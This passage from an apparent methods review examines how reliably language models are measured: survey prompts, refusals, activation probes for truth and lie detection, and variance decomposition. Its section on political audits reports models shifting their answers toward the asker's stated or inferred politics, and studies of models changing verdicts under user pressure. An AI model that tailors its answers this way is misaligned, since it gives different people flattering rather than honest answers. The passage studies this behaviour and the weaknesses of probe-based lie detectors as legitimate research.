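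The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 (42%) of the 117 model-question pairs where it could be calculated. It exceeded 1 on six of ten items for GPT-4o but only two for GPT-4o-mini, so the larger model was not steadier. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

### Claude's zero spread

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a seed spread of zero on all ten items. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this to the design, since Anthropic's service accepts no seed, and they treat the zero as a lower bound. It does not show that Claude always repeats itself. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Didenko and colleagues quote, even temperature 0 is not fully deterministic, and the same model's results varied at temperature 0 in the counting test described earlier.

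The zero gives little information, as the item on homosexuality shows. This item asks how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Claude's answers under 25 of the other 29 prompts differed from its answer under the first standard prompt.

That reference answer cannot have been Claude's most common one, although Nguyen and Ahmad describe it that way. Only 5 of the 30 prompts produced it. If no answer had occurred more than five times, the 30 answers would have covered at least six different scores, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 or more. The actual standard deviation was 1.23, so some other answer must have been more common. The ten seed runs used the same prompt as the reference. A researcher who did only those reruns would probably have recorded the reference score with no sign of uncertainty, even though 25 of the 30 prompts did not produce it.

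The count of 25 may also overstate the disagreement, because it treats a change from 8 to 9 the same as a change from 2 to 9. The standard deviation of 1.23 suggests that most answers were within a point or two of each other. Claude may have treated homosexuality as justifiable under every prompt while giving different numbers.

Ordinary run-to-run variation could explain some of the changes, because the 30 prompts had no repeat control for Claude. The description of the settings is also inconsistent. According to one passage, commercial models ran at their default temperature throughout, but according to another, every model answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0.

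Repeats from a different task suggest that such variation between runs is probably small. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted each described person's survey answers ten times at temperature 0.2. Its agreement with itself was 0.970 on one question and 0.976 on another, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The default temperature is normally higher, so the cultural-map items would still need their own repeats.

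### Problems with the noise-to-signal ratio

Claude passes the test on the homosexuality item, with a ratio of 1.23 / 2.16 = 0.57, because the models' average answers differ widely. That spread, the denominator of the ratio, depends on which models the researchers included. In a panel of more similar models with a spread of 1.0, Claude would fail with the same answers, because its ratio would be 1.23. The label "cultural signal" is also too strong, since models can differ on a survey item for reasons such as a tendency to choose high numbers.

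Adding the two standard deviations overstates the combined noise if the sources are independent. In that case variances add, so the combined spread is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), and two spreads of 0.5 combine to 0.71 instead of 1.0. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper bound. With the square-root formula, their published spreads leave about 37 of the 117 pairs (32%) above 1, so the problem is still common, though less so than the headline figure suggests.

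For the open models, the two spreads also come from runs at different temperatures, 1.0 for the seed runs and 0 for the prompt runs. A researcher working at temperature 0 would see little of the seed noise that the ratio includes.

The 30 prompts behind this spread may not all be versions of the same request. The friendly ones invite the model to "take a moment to share your honest thoughts", and the combative ones tell it to answer "directly and decisively". An instruction to be decisive could reasonably favour an extreme score on a scale from 1 to 10. Both tones shifted the average model towards self-expression and secular values. Random noise would tend to cancel out across models, so the common direction suggests that the models were responding to something in the instructions.

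The descriptions of the respondent differ in meaning too. "You are an average human being" could be a request to estimate what people around the world think, whereas "You are a person" lets the model answer as any person. "You are a world citizen" suggests a political outlook. Reporting the spread across the ten descriptions in the standard tone separately from the effect of tone would show how much of the instability comes from changing the description, which is the milder change.

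### Refusals that look like stability

Llama3.1-8B gave no usable answer on homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model trained for Arabic, gave none on national pride. Scoring these refusals as zero spread would have made the models look perfectly reliable on those items, because a model that always refuses a question never changes its answer. Nguyen and Ahmad instead left the ratio undefined and did not plot either model on the map.

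Their rule catches only near-total refusal, because it treats a spread as defined once there are two usable replies. AceGPT's ratio of 0.00 on respect for authority therefore looks as good as GPT-4o-mini's on abortion, even though only 3 of 10 seed runs and 15 of 30 prompts gave usable replies. For the importance of God, AceGPT's prompt spread of zero rests on four replies. The missing replies could have differed by any amount, so each spread should be reported with its number of usable replies.

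Refusals can also affect an average position. Mistral-7B gave usable answers on abortion and on the importance of God under only 18 of the 30 prompts. If one tone produced more refusals than another, part of the model's 2.4-unit shift may reflect which prompts it answered.

Filling in missing answers creates a different error. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad gave AceGPT the midpoint of the scale for national pride, which placed it nearest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They do not treat this as its real position, because a midpoint that the researcher supplies never varies. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the result. An earlier version of the item on God asked about "the role of God", partly to get answers from AceGPT, and its median ratio was 1.45. With the original survey wording, the median fell to 0.95.

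### What remains of the Western clustering

The broad finding about self-expression held. Under the standard tone, all ten models with a position on the map, including the Chinese models, fell in its self-expressive half. Their average position was (2.97, 0.59), only 0.39 units from the GPT position that Tao and colleagues reported. This result is much more stable than any single model's coordinates because it averages over many prompts and models.

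The models were more spread out on the other axis, ranging from −1.72 to 3.96, so "Western" describes them less precisely than "self-expressive". All the questions were in English, and Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the clustering at least as much to this way of questioning models as to the models' training data.

A low ratio does not make a position believable either. Qwen2.5-3B was the only model with no item above 1, yet its position was so far towards secular values that Nguyen and Ahmad had to mark it above the top edge of their map. They therefore describe the ratio as a test of reliability, which is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

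### Later tests found steadier averages

Several later studies found smaller effects of wording than Röttger and colleagues did. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared official and reworded versions of the Political Compass statements. Across items, the average answers to the two versions correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 in English, Spanish and French. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models an 18-item questionnaire ten times each in its original and reworded forms. The scale averages for the two forms correlated at 0.99 and differed by 0.15 scale points on average.

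Both results concern averages, which can hide changes in individual answers. A correlation also does not reflect any shift that affects all items equally. For example, if rewording raised every answer by one point, the correlation would still be 1.

The evidence is less reassuring for single answers. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) used ChatGPT-4o-mini to generate 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each, and gave them to five models at temperature 0. In the best models, about 90% of answers matched the majority answer for their question. However, a model that answers "Yes" to nearly everything will also score well on this measure. If it answers "Yes" 90% of the time regardless of the question, two unrelated answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

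Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. In the example, 90% observed agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Among the five real models, kappa ranged from 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate. One set of paraphrases includes both "Should governments eliminate tuition fees for university-level education?" and "Would it be fair to make university education accessible without financial burden?". A person could think free university is fair but oppose it as government policy. Only one author checked the paraphrases, so we don't know how often two readers would have disagreed about whether they were equivalent.

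Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) report a large difference by model size in *QSTN*, a paper describing their survey software. After paraphrasing, 66% of the responses from Llama-3.3-70B were fully robust, compared with 2% from Llama-3.2-1B.

Didenko and colleagues tested whether the ranking of models was stable, rather than their scores. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible choices, and had three experts screen them. They ran 20 models at temperature 0 at least 30 times per scenario. For the typical model, about 99.5% of repeated answers agreed. But the average share of secular or emancipative choices was 80% when models judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted on a user's behalf. The ranking was more consistent than chance across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, although some mid-ranked models moved 9 to 14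 places.

Option order could account for some of that stable ranking. Didenko and colleagues kept the two choices in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could identify it automatically. A model that favours the second option would therefore score high in every role. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to rerun some models with the order balanced. They also did not reword the scenarios, so the ranking may be less stable across wordings than across roles.

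### A political audit that depends on who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, kept the questions the same and changed what the prompt said about the person asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions.

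For the main comparison, the researchers chose the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. They recorded whether each model's answer was closer to those of Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning respondents. In some conditions, they put a sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question".

| Stated identity of the asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
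|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | Within 5 points of the above |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Decoding noise does not explain the shifts that Törnberg and Schimmel found. They ran the main conditions four times at temperature 1.0 and once with greedy decoding, and measured each shift as a change in distance from Democratic respondents' answers. The conservative cue increased that distance by an average of 0.148 in the original run, 0.150 over the four runs and 0.148 under greedy decoding. Even in the noisiest condition, repeated answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of only 0.034.

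The partisan cues clearly shifted the models further right than left, but the ratio between the two shifts is unreliable. Törnberg and Schimmel report a rightward shift 8.0 times as large as the leftward one. The leftward shift was so small (0.010 in the original run and 0.000 over four runs) that the ratio could have taken almost any large value. The models also had less room to move left because they were already closer to Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions.

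Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models adapt to an audience they infer, even when the prompt does not describe one. On the 30 most partisan questions, they asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the prompt did not state the asker's identity, the models picked the answer Democrats favour in 75% of cases, compared with 87% when the asker was progressive and 19% when the asker was conservative. When asked to describe the unnamed asker, the models mostly described a researcher, pollster or academic.

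These replies are suggestive, but models' accounts of their own behaviour can be wrong, as Törnberg and Schimmel note. A model might also pick the answer it considers best and then assume the asker wants it. The models rated the unnamed asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

A model might instead treat the partisan sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Two other cues avoid this ambiguity by introducing the asker as a researcher at a think tank, either the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress. These cues produced the same pattern with smaller shifts. Models therefore probably do adapt to the asker, but the largest shifts may combine adaptation with role-play.

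### Measurement error or the real finding

Whether the shift counts as error depends on what the researcher claims to measure. Suppose a model supports the tram line whenever a cyclist asks and opposes it whenever a driver asks. Its answers are perfectly predictable, but it doesn't support the tram in general. A researcher studying the model's opinion on trams should therefore treat the asker's identity as a source of error, and vary and report it. If the study is about what the model tells drivers, the asker's identity is part of the research question.

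An average over askers can also hide the main result. Suppose a model's answers are closer to Democrats' on 75% of questions from unidentified users, 90% from progressives and 25% from conservatives. If the three groups send 60%, 20% and 20% of the questions, the overall figure is 0.6 × 75 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 25 = 68%. This is close to the figure for unidentified users and does not show that conservatives mostly receive conservative answers.

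Removing the asker from the prompt does not solve the problem, because any wording can suggest an asker. Törnberg and Schimmel tried an "ordinary American", a student and a retiree as askers. The average shifts on the 30 most partisan questions were between −0.008 and +0.035, compared with +0.469 for the conservative Republican. The left lean is therefore not limited to prompts that look like an academic audit, but it describes the model's answers to only a limited range of askers.

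People also adjust their answers to an interviewer, and survey researchers don't conclude from this that people have no opinions. The comparison is only partly apt, because the conservative cue moved all six models from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones, which is hard to describe as a small distortion of a settled view. Röttger and colleagues suggest a middle position. Models gave the same opinion on some statements however the researchers asked, while on others each answer was more like a draw from a range of opinions. They recommend "local" claims, which name the setting in which the model expressed the opinion.

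A shift is more credible if it recurs when the researcher rewords the prompt. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tested this for shifts caused by the deployment setting. Changing the setting significantly altered models' choices between countries in 37% of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 10%. The effect of the setting also appeared under the alternative wording. The same test for the political audit would use several sentences that identify the asker as conservative without asking for a conservative answer.

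Even a tendency to adapt to users may not be a single stable trait. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models judge 240 moral situations, then replayed each conversation with and without an added line in which the user either stated the opposite opinion or merely disputed the answer. Across ten models, the rankings by how much each model moved under the two kinds of pressure were on average uncorrelated (−0.01).

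Huang and Zhang also asked each model to judge every situation 21 times beforehand. Opposing opinions had the largest effect where those 21 answers were divided, but they also had an effect where the answers were unanimous. When all 21 answers from Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had agreed, the model changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often after a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently than in matched replays without that statement.

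## Probes trained on a model's internal activations

Activation probes are classifiers that take a model's activations as input instead of its answers. They involve no sampling, so their scores are almost perfectly repeatable. In several tests, however, adding the word "not" reversed the scores.

### How an activation probe works

A recent example comes from Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They ran sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" through four open models and recorded the activations at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a vector *h* of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. For each layer, they trained a classifier of the form

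P(true) = σ(w · h)

The product w · h is the sum of the numbers in *h*, each multiplied by its weight in *w*, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights until sentences labelled true score high and sentences labelled false score low. Researchers call the resulting *w* a truth direction. Poulis and colleagues first subtract the average activation from *h*, while others add a constant *b* to the sum, giving σ(w · h + b).

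The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every false sentence scores above every true one.

Rerunning a trained probe changes its scores only by rounding error, but retraining it can change them more because some training methods produce different weights from different seeds. The decoding contract should therefore also list the probe's training data and training seed.

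### What negation reveals

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new sentences of that kind. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, so true sentences consistently scored lower than false ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both affirmative and negated sentences.

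A probe could produce this pattern by detecting whether the city and country belong together. Let *t* be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *m* be 1 if the city is in the country named and −1 if it isn't. Suppose the probe's score, before σ, is at + bm. In affirmative sentences *m* equals *t*, and in negated ones it equals −t, so the score is

Affirmative: (a + b)t

Negated: (a − b)t

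With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 1.0, true affirmative sentences score 1.4 and false ones −1.4, while true negated sentences score −0.6 and false ones 0.6. The probe therefore classifies every affirmative sentence correctly and every negated sentence incorrectly. The arithmetic is the same as for the slot advantage. Scores on affirmative sentences depend only on the sum *a* + *b*, so neither rerunning those sentences nor testing more of them can show how much of the score comes from truth.

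Poulis and colleagues estimated how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along a direction that reverses under negation and how much lay along one that doesn't. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% and the other for about 10%. The shares were about equal at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse dominated in the middle layers. A researcher who chose layer 7 and tested only affirmative sentences would have had a highly accurate and repeatable probe that failed on negated ones.

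Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had found a similar failure in LLaMA-30B. They trained probes on affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, then tested them on statements about science and on negated versions of those statements. About half the negated statements were true. The table shows the accuracy of the best of ten probes at each layer.

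| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

For the right-hand column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. The probes still did little better than chance.

Levinstein and Herrmann list features that could coincide with truth in the training data, such as "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". The first cannot fully explain the middle column, because a probe that followed it would label every negated statement false and be right about half the time, well above the 37% in that column. A feature that partly reverses under negation, like *m*, fits better.

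A model's activations may still contain the relevant information when a probe fails to transfer to a new kind of text. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new probes on negated statements and tested them on other negated statements. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy did not suffer, so the activations still separated true from false. They concluded that the earlier failures came from the trained probes, not from the model's representations. Testing an existing probe on new text shows whether it can be reused there, but finding out what the activations contain requires training a new probe on that kind of text.

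### Changing the surface but not the meaning

Haller and colleagues used the same train-and-test-again method with changes that should not affect whether a statement is true. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged them into the word order of the film character Yoda. Probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple true–false statements in their original form. The AUC fell as the changes made the text less probable under the model, and it also fell on three other datasets.

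They summarise each decline as a "standardised" slope, which was −0.43 for a linear probe on the true–false statements and −1.76 for a non-linear one on MMLU. If they had standardised both variables, a slope with a single predictor could not go below −1, so they must have used a different scaling. The slopes are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. Typos may also remove information, for example by making a chemical element's name unrecognisable. Translation lowered the AUC sharply without making the text more improbable, so unfamiliar text cannot be the whole cause.

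*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much larger drop from ordinary rewording. Zolfaghari gave five models extra training, on correct answers to produce an "honest" variant of each and on incorrect answers to produce a "dishonest" one. Probes distinguished the two variants' activations with an AUC of at least 0.9997, but the AUC was only 0.52 to 0.59 on 106 held-out questions that Zolfaghari had reworded.

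Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depended on the phrasing of the training questions, but two other results make this doubtful. The probes transferred well to MMLU, with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00, although its questions cover other subjects in different words. The AUC was also almost the same for each kind of rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.53 after word substitutions, 0.53 after changes in sentence structure and 0.52 after translation into another language and back. If the probes depended on phrasing, replacing a few words should lower the AUC less than translation does.

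Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, so the variants in the rewording test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment. The comparison needs a control that uses the 106 questions in their original wording on the later variants, because the drop could otherwise come from the new variants instead of the new wording. The probes also distinguish two versions of a model, so even a result with that control would provide little evidence about probes that distinguish true from false sentences.

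### A stable average with unstable facts

*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found much less sensitivity to rewording. The researchers trained probes on the activations of eight models. Some probes predicted whether a statement was true, and others predicted from a question whether the model would answer it correctly. A language model wrote ten paraphrases of each test item, and about eight passed a check that they kept the same meaning. The researchers then scored the probes on ten sets of paraphrases without retraining them.

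The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like the AUC, is higher when positive cases are ranked above negative ones. Its largest standard deviation across the ten sets was 3 percentage points, in the question version for Mistral-7B. With ten sets, that usually means a gap of about 9 points between the best and the worst.

Scores for individual facts were often much less stable. Many statements had nearly the same score under every paraphrase, but for others the standard deviation was as high as 0.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, that means roughly half the wordings scored near 0 and the rest near 1.

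Both findings can hold because changes to individual items can cancel out in the total, as they did in the refusal scores. Suppose a probe has a 10% chance of misclassifying each of 1,000 statements, independently for each of ten wordings. Its accuracy on each wording will be about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.95 percentage points, yet it will misclassify about 65% of the statements under at least one wording (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real errors are less independent, since the scores for many of Mahaut and colleagues' facts hardly changed between wordings. Their result supports using such a probe to estimate how many statements in a large set are false, but judging a single statement requires several wordings.

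The changes each study made to its test sentences also help to explain why Mahaut and colleagues found a milder effect than Haller and colleagues. Fluent paraphrases of short Wikipedia facts stay closer to the training sentences than typos or Yoda's word order do. Mahaut and colleagues also trained their statement probes on about 54,000 examples, which gave the classifier more variety to learn from.

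The stability of probe results also depends on the model. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) varied the labels in its queries, using True/False, Valid/Invalid or Yes/No. Probe results for Llama-3.1 remained stable, but those for Gemma-2 changed substantially, especially in the earlier layers.

### Probes trained without labels

Labels limit researchers to statements whose truth they already know. Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS) to avoid this. CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trains a probe to give them probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. With p⁺ and p⁻ for the two outputs, training minimises

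[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not single out truth. For any yes/no feature of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can return p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present and the reverse when it is absent. Both terms of the loss are then always 0, so a probe that detects only whether the number of letters is even gets the best possible score.

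The proof does not show that training will find such a probe, so the researchers tested whether it does, using film reviews and the model Chinchilla-70B. They added "Banana" to the end of a randomly chosen half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. The probes then did no better than chance at identifying whether a review was positive. Of 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights, many distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

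Fixing the training seed would have hidden this variation, just as a fixed seed hides the spread of sampled answers.

A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether the word giving Alice's opinion matched the final label. Some models were more resistant. On the instruction-trained T5-FLAN-XXL, the probes reliably predicted Alice's opinion only when the prompt repeated it several times.

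The researchers also tried three natural prompts on TruthfulQA. The first asked only whether an answer was true, the second added an instruction to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed that instruction to a Professor Smith. The two longer prompts gave better accuracy for Chinchilla, but the differences were less systematic in two other models. Farquhar and colleagues call these details irrelevant to truth, which is debatable for the instruction to avoid myths because it may change how the model processes the question. Poulis and colleagues found that telling a model to assess correctness changed the truth directions. The instructions are therefore part of the formulation even when the model never writes an answer.

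Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes were only 50–57% accurate. At the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, which suggests that they had mostly learned to detect "not".

### Control tasks and rival features

A flexible probe may score well because it has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. Their measure, selectivity, is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

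| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large non-linear one could have achieved much of its accuracy by memorising words.

A truth probe can have high selectivity without detecting truth. For example, a probe that detects whether a city and country belong together would fail on random labels and have high selectivity, but it would be wrong about negated sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, therefore overstates what selectivity shows about truth probes when it states that high selectivity means a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

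A control can instead target a suspected shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

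Researchers can also test how well a statement's wording alone predicts whether it is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes by Marks and Tegmark with a classifier that uses only words and short phrases. After training on "larger than" sentences about numbers, this classifier judged 0% of "smaller than" sentences correctly, because a large first number suggests that a "larger than" sentence is true but a "smaller than" sentence is false. The published probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, which suggests that it relied on much the same cue. The probe for a 70-billion-parameter model was right 55% of the time.

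Sometimes another feature matches truth in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on examples where the true answer was also the one the instructions prescribed. Testing on more examples of this kind could not show whether a probe tracked truth or the instructions. Adding labelled examples in which the two answers differed to the training data produced a probe with an AUC of 1.000 at the final layer of the main model tested.

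Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing lie-detection probes they tested failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

### Testing on held-out forms

Splitting a dataset at random puts the same sentence patterns in both the training and test sets, and may put identical activations in both. Zolfaghari found exact duplicates, which can arise from short or formulaic replies. A probe can classify a duplicate correctly by matching it to its copy. Keeping all copies and paraphrases of a question in the same set prevents this. Testing robustness also requires holding out a whole sentence form, for instance by training without negated sentences and then testing on them.

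Probes tend to score lower on a dataset they weren't trained on. Mahaut and colleagues' statement probes lost 0.15 to 0.31 on the study's measure when tested on a different set of facts, but still scored 0.59 to 0.81, where chance is 0.5. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes for correct answers had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97 on held-out TruthfulQA questions across 11 models, but only 0.39 to 0.66 when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Training on several datasets together raised this to 0.73 to 0.91 in instruction-trained models with at least a billion parameters.

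Training a probe on many kinds of data leaves fewer unfamiliar kinds to test it on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, while a probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them. The second result shows that a shared direction exists for the kinds of data used in training. To learn whether that direction extends to another kind of lie, the researchers would have to leave one kind out of the training data and test the probe on it.

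## Separating the sources of variation and planning the runs

Suppose a model gets 67% of a set of questions right. The score would probably have been a little higher or lower with other questions, another wording, a different order of options or another run. Researchers can estimate how much each of these adds to the variation in the score, and then use their model calls where they reduce that variation most.

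### Splitting the variance of a score

Score each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The law of total variance splits the variance of these scores into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var_q(E[Y | q]) + E_q[Var(Y | q)]

The first part of the total variance is the variance between questions (*q*) in their average score. The second is the variance among answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. Unlike the standard deviations in Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio, these two variances add up exactly to the total.

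For example, a model answers five questions, each under many wordings. It always gets two right, gets another two right under half the wordings, and always gets the last one wrong. The question averages (their accessibilities) are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which have a variance of 0.14. Only the two mixed questions vary across wordings, each with a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages 0.10 over all five questions. The total variance is 0.24, so wording accounts for 42% of it.

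In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied this split to eight models on widely used benchmarks. They added typos and extra spaces to the questions, padded the prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and used paraphrases. These changes accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models. The share was lower but still over a quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

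These shares are upper bounds, as Romanou and colleagues point out, because they ran each version of a question only once and therefore could not separate run-to-run variation from the effect of the prompt. Repeating the runs allows a split into three parts, with *f* for the formulation and *r* for the run:

Var(Y) = Var_q(E[Y | q]) + E_q[Var_f(E[Y | q, f])] + E_q,f[Var_r(Y | q, f)]

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time under one wording and 50% of the time under another. Its average success rate is 0.7, so the total variance for the question is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Of this, 0.04 comes from the difference between the wordings, and (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17 comes from variation between runs of the same wording. A study with one run per wording would attribute all 0.21 to wording, although wording contributed less than a fifth of it.

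Faghih and colleagues' results for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA give a more realistic figure. Two answers disagreed 6.6% of the time under the same wording and 17.2% of the time under different wordings. For scores of 0 and 1, the chance that two independent answers disagree is twice the variance, so the run variance was 0.033 and the combined variance 0.086, which leaves 0.053 for wording. Wording caused about 62% of the variation within a question, but running each wording only once would have attributed all of it to wording. These answers were sampled. Reruns usually disagree less under greedy decoding, so single runs should overstate wording's share by less.

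### Questions as a source of error

Lowering the temperature can make reruns agree without making the score less uncertain. Suppose one model has a 70% chance of getting any question right, and another always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong. Both have a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. All of the first model's variance is between runs, and all of the second's is between questions. The second model therefore gets the same score on every rerun. But if each were tested on new sets of questions, both scores would vary by the same amount.

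In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found this trade-off in real comparisons between models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, variation between runs was larger than variation between questions at temperature 0.8 and smaller at temperature 0.2. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

Wang therefore objects to error bars that come only from reruns. In one example, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, a score near 50 has a standard deviation of 5 across random sets of 100 questions, so a gap of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better.

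Whether the choice of questions counts as a source of error depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions like them. Variance between questions adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy, so a difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

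In an example from NIST's *New Report*, an online summary of that publication, a set of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid, but their scores varied for different reasons. The models were less consistent from one attempt to the next on the arguments, while more of the variation on the tables lay between questions. More attempts per question would therefore help more with the arguments, and more questions would help more with the tables.

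### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends the same split to any number of sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced it in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement, and language testers have long used it to measure how much a mark depends on the examiner, the task and the occasion. *How many prompts, models, and runs* (Kishore, 2026), a methods tutorial for applied linguists, applies it to language models that mark written English. Its data are all simulated, so its numbers illustrate the method and do not describe any real model.

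The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish. In the tutorial, this is a set of 120 requests from learners asking a professor for more time, each marked from 0 to 5 for appropriateness. The facets are the conditions a researcher could reasonably have chosen differently, here the wording of the marking instructions, the model and the run. The design is crossed, meaning that every request is marked in five runs of each combination of four wordings and three models, for a total of 7,200 marks.

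A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the variance that each source contributes.

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 1.089 | Some requests get higher marks overall (the signal) |
| Wording | 0.053 | Some wordings give higher marks to everyone |
| Model | 0.077 | Some models give higher marks to everyone |
| Request × wording | 0.052 | Wordings rank the requests differently |
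| Request × model | 0.154 | Models rank the requests differently |
| Wording × model | 0.009 | A wording raises marks more for some models |
| Request × wording × model | 0.072 | Rankings depend on the particular combination |
| Run and remainder | 0.108 | Marks change when nothing else does |

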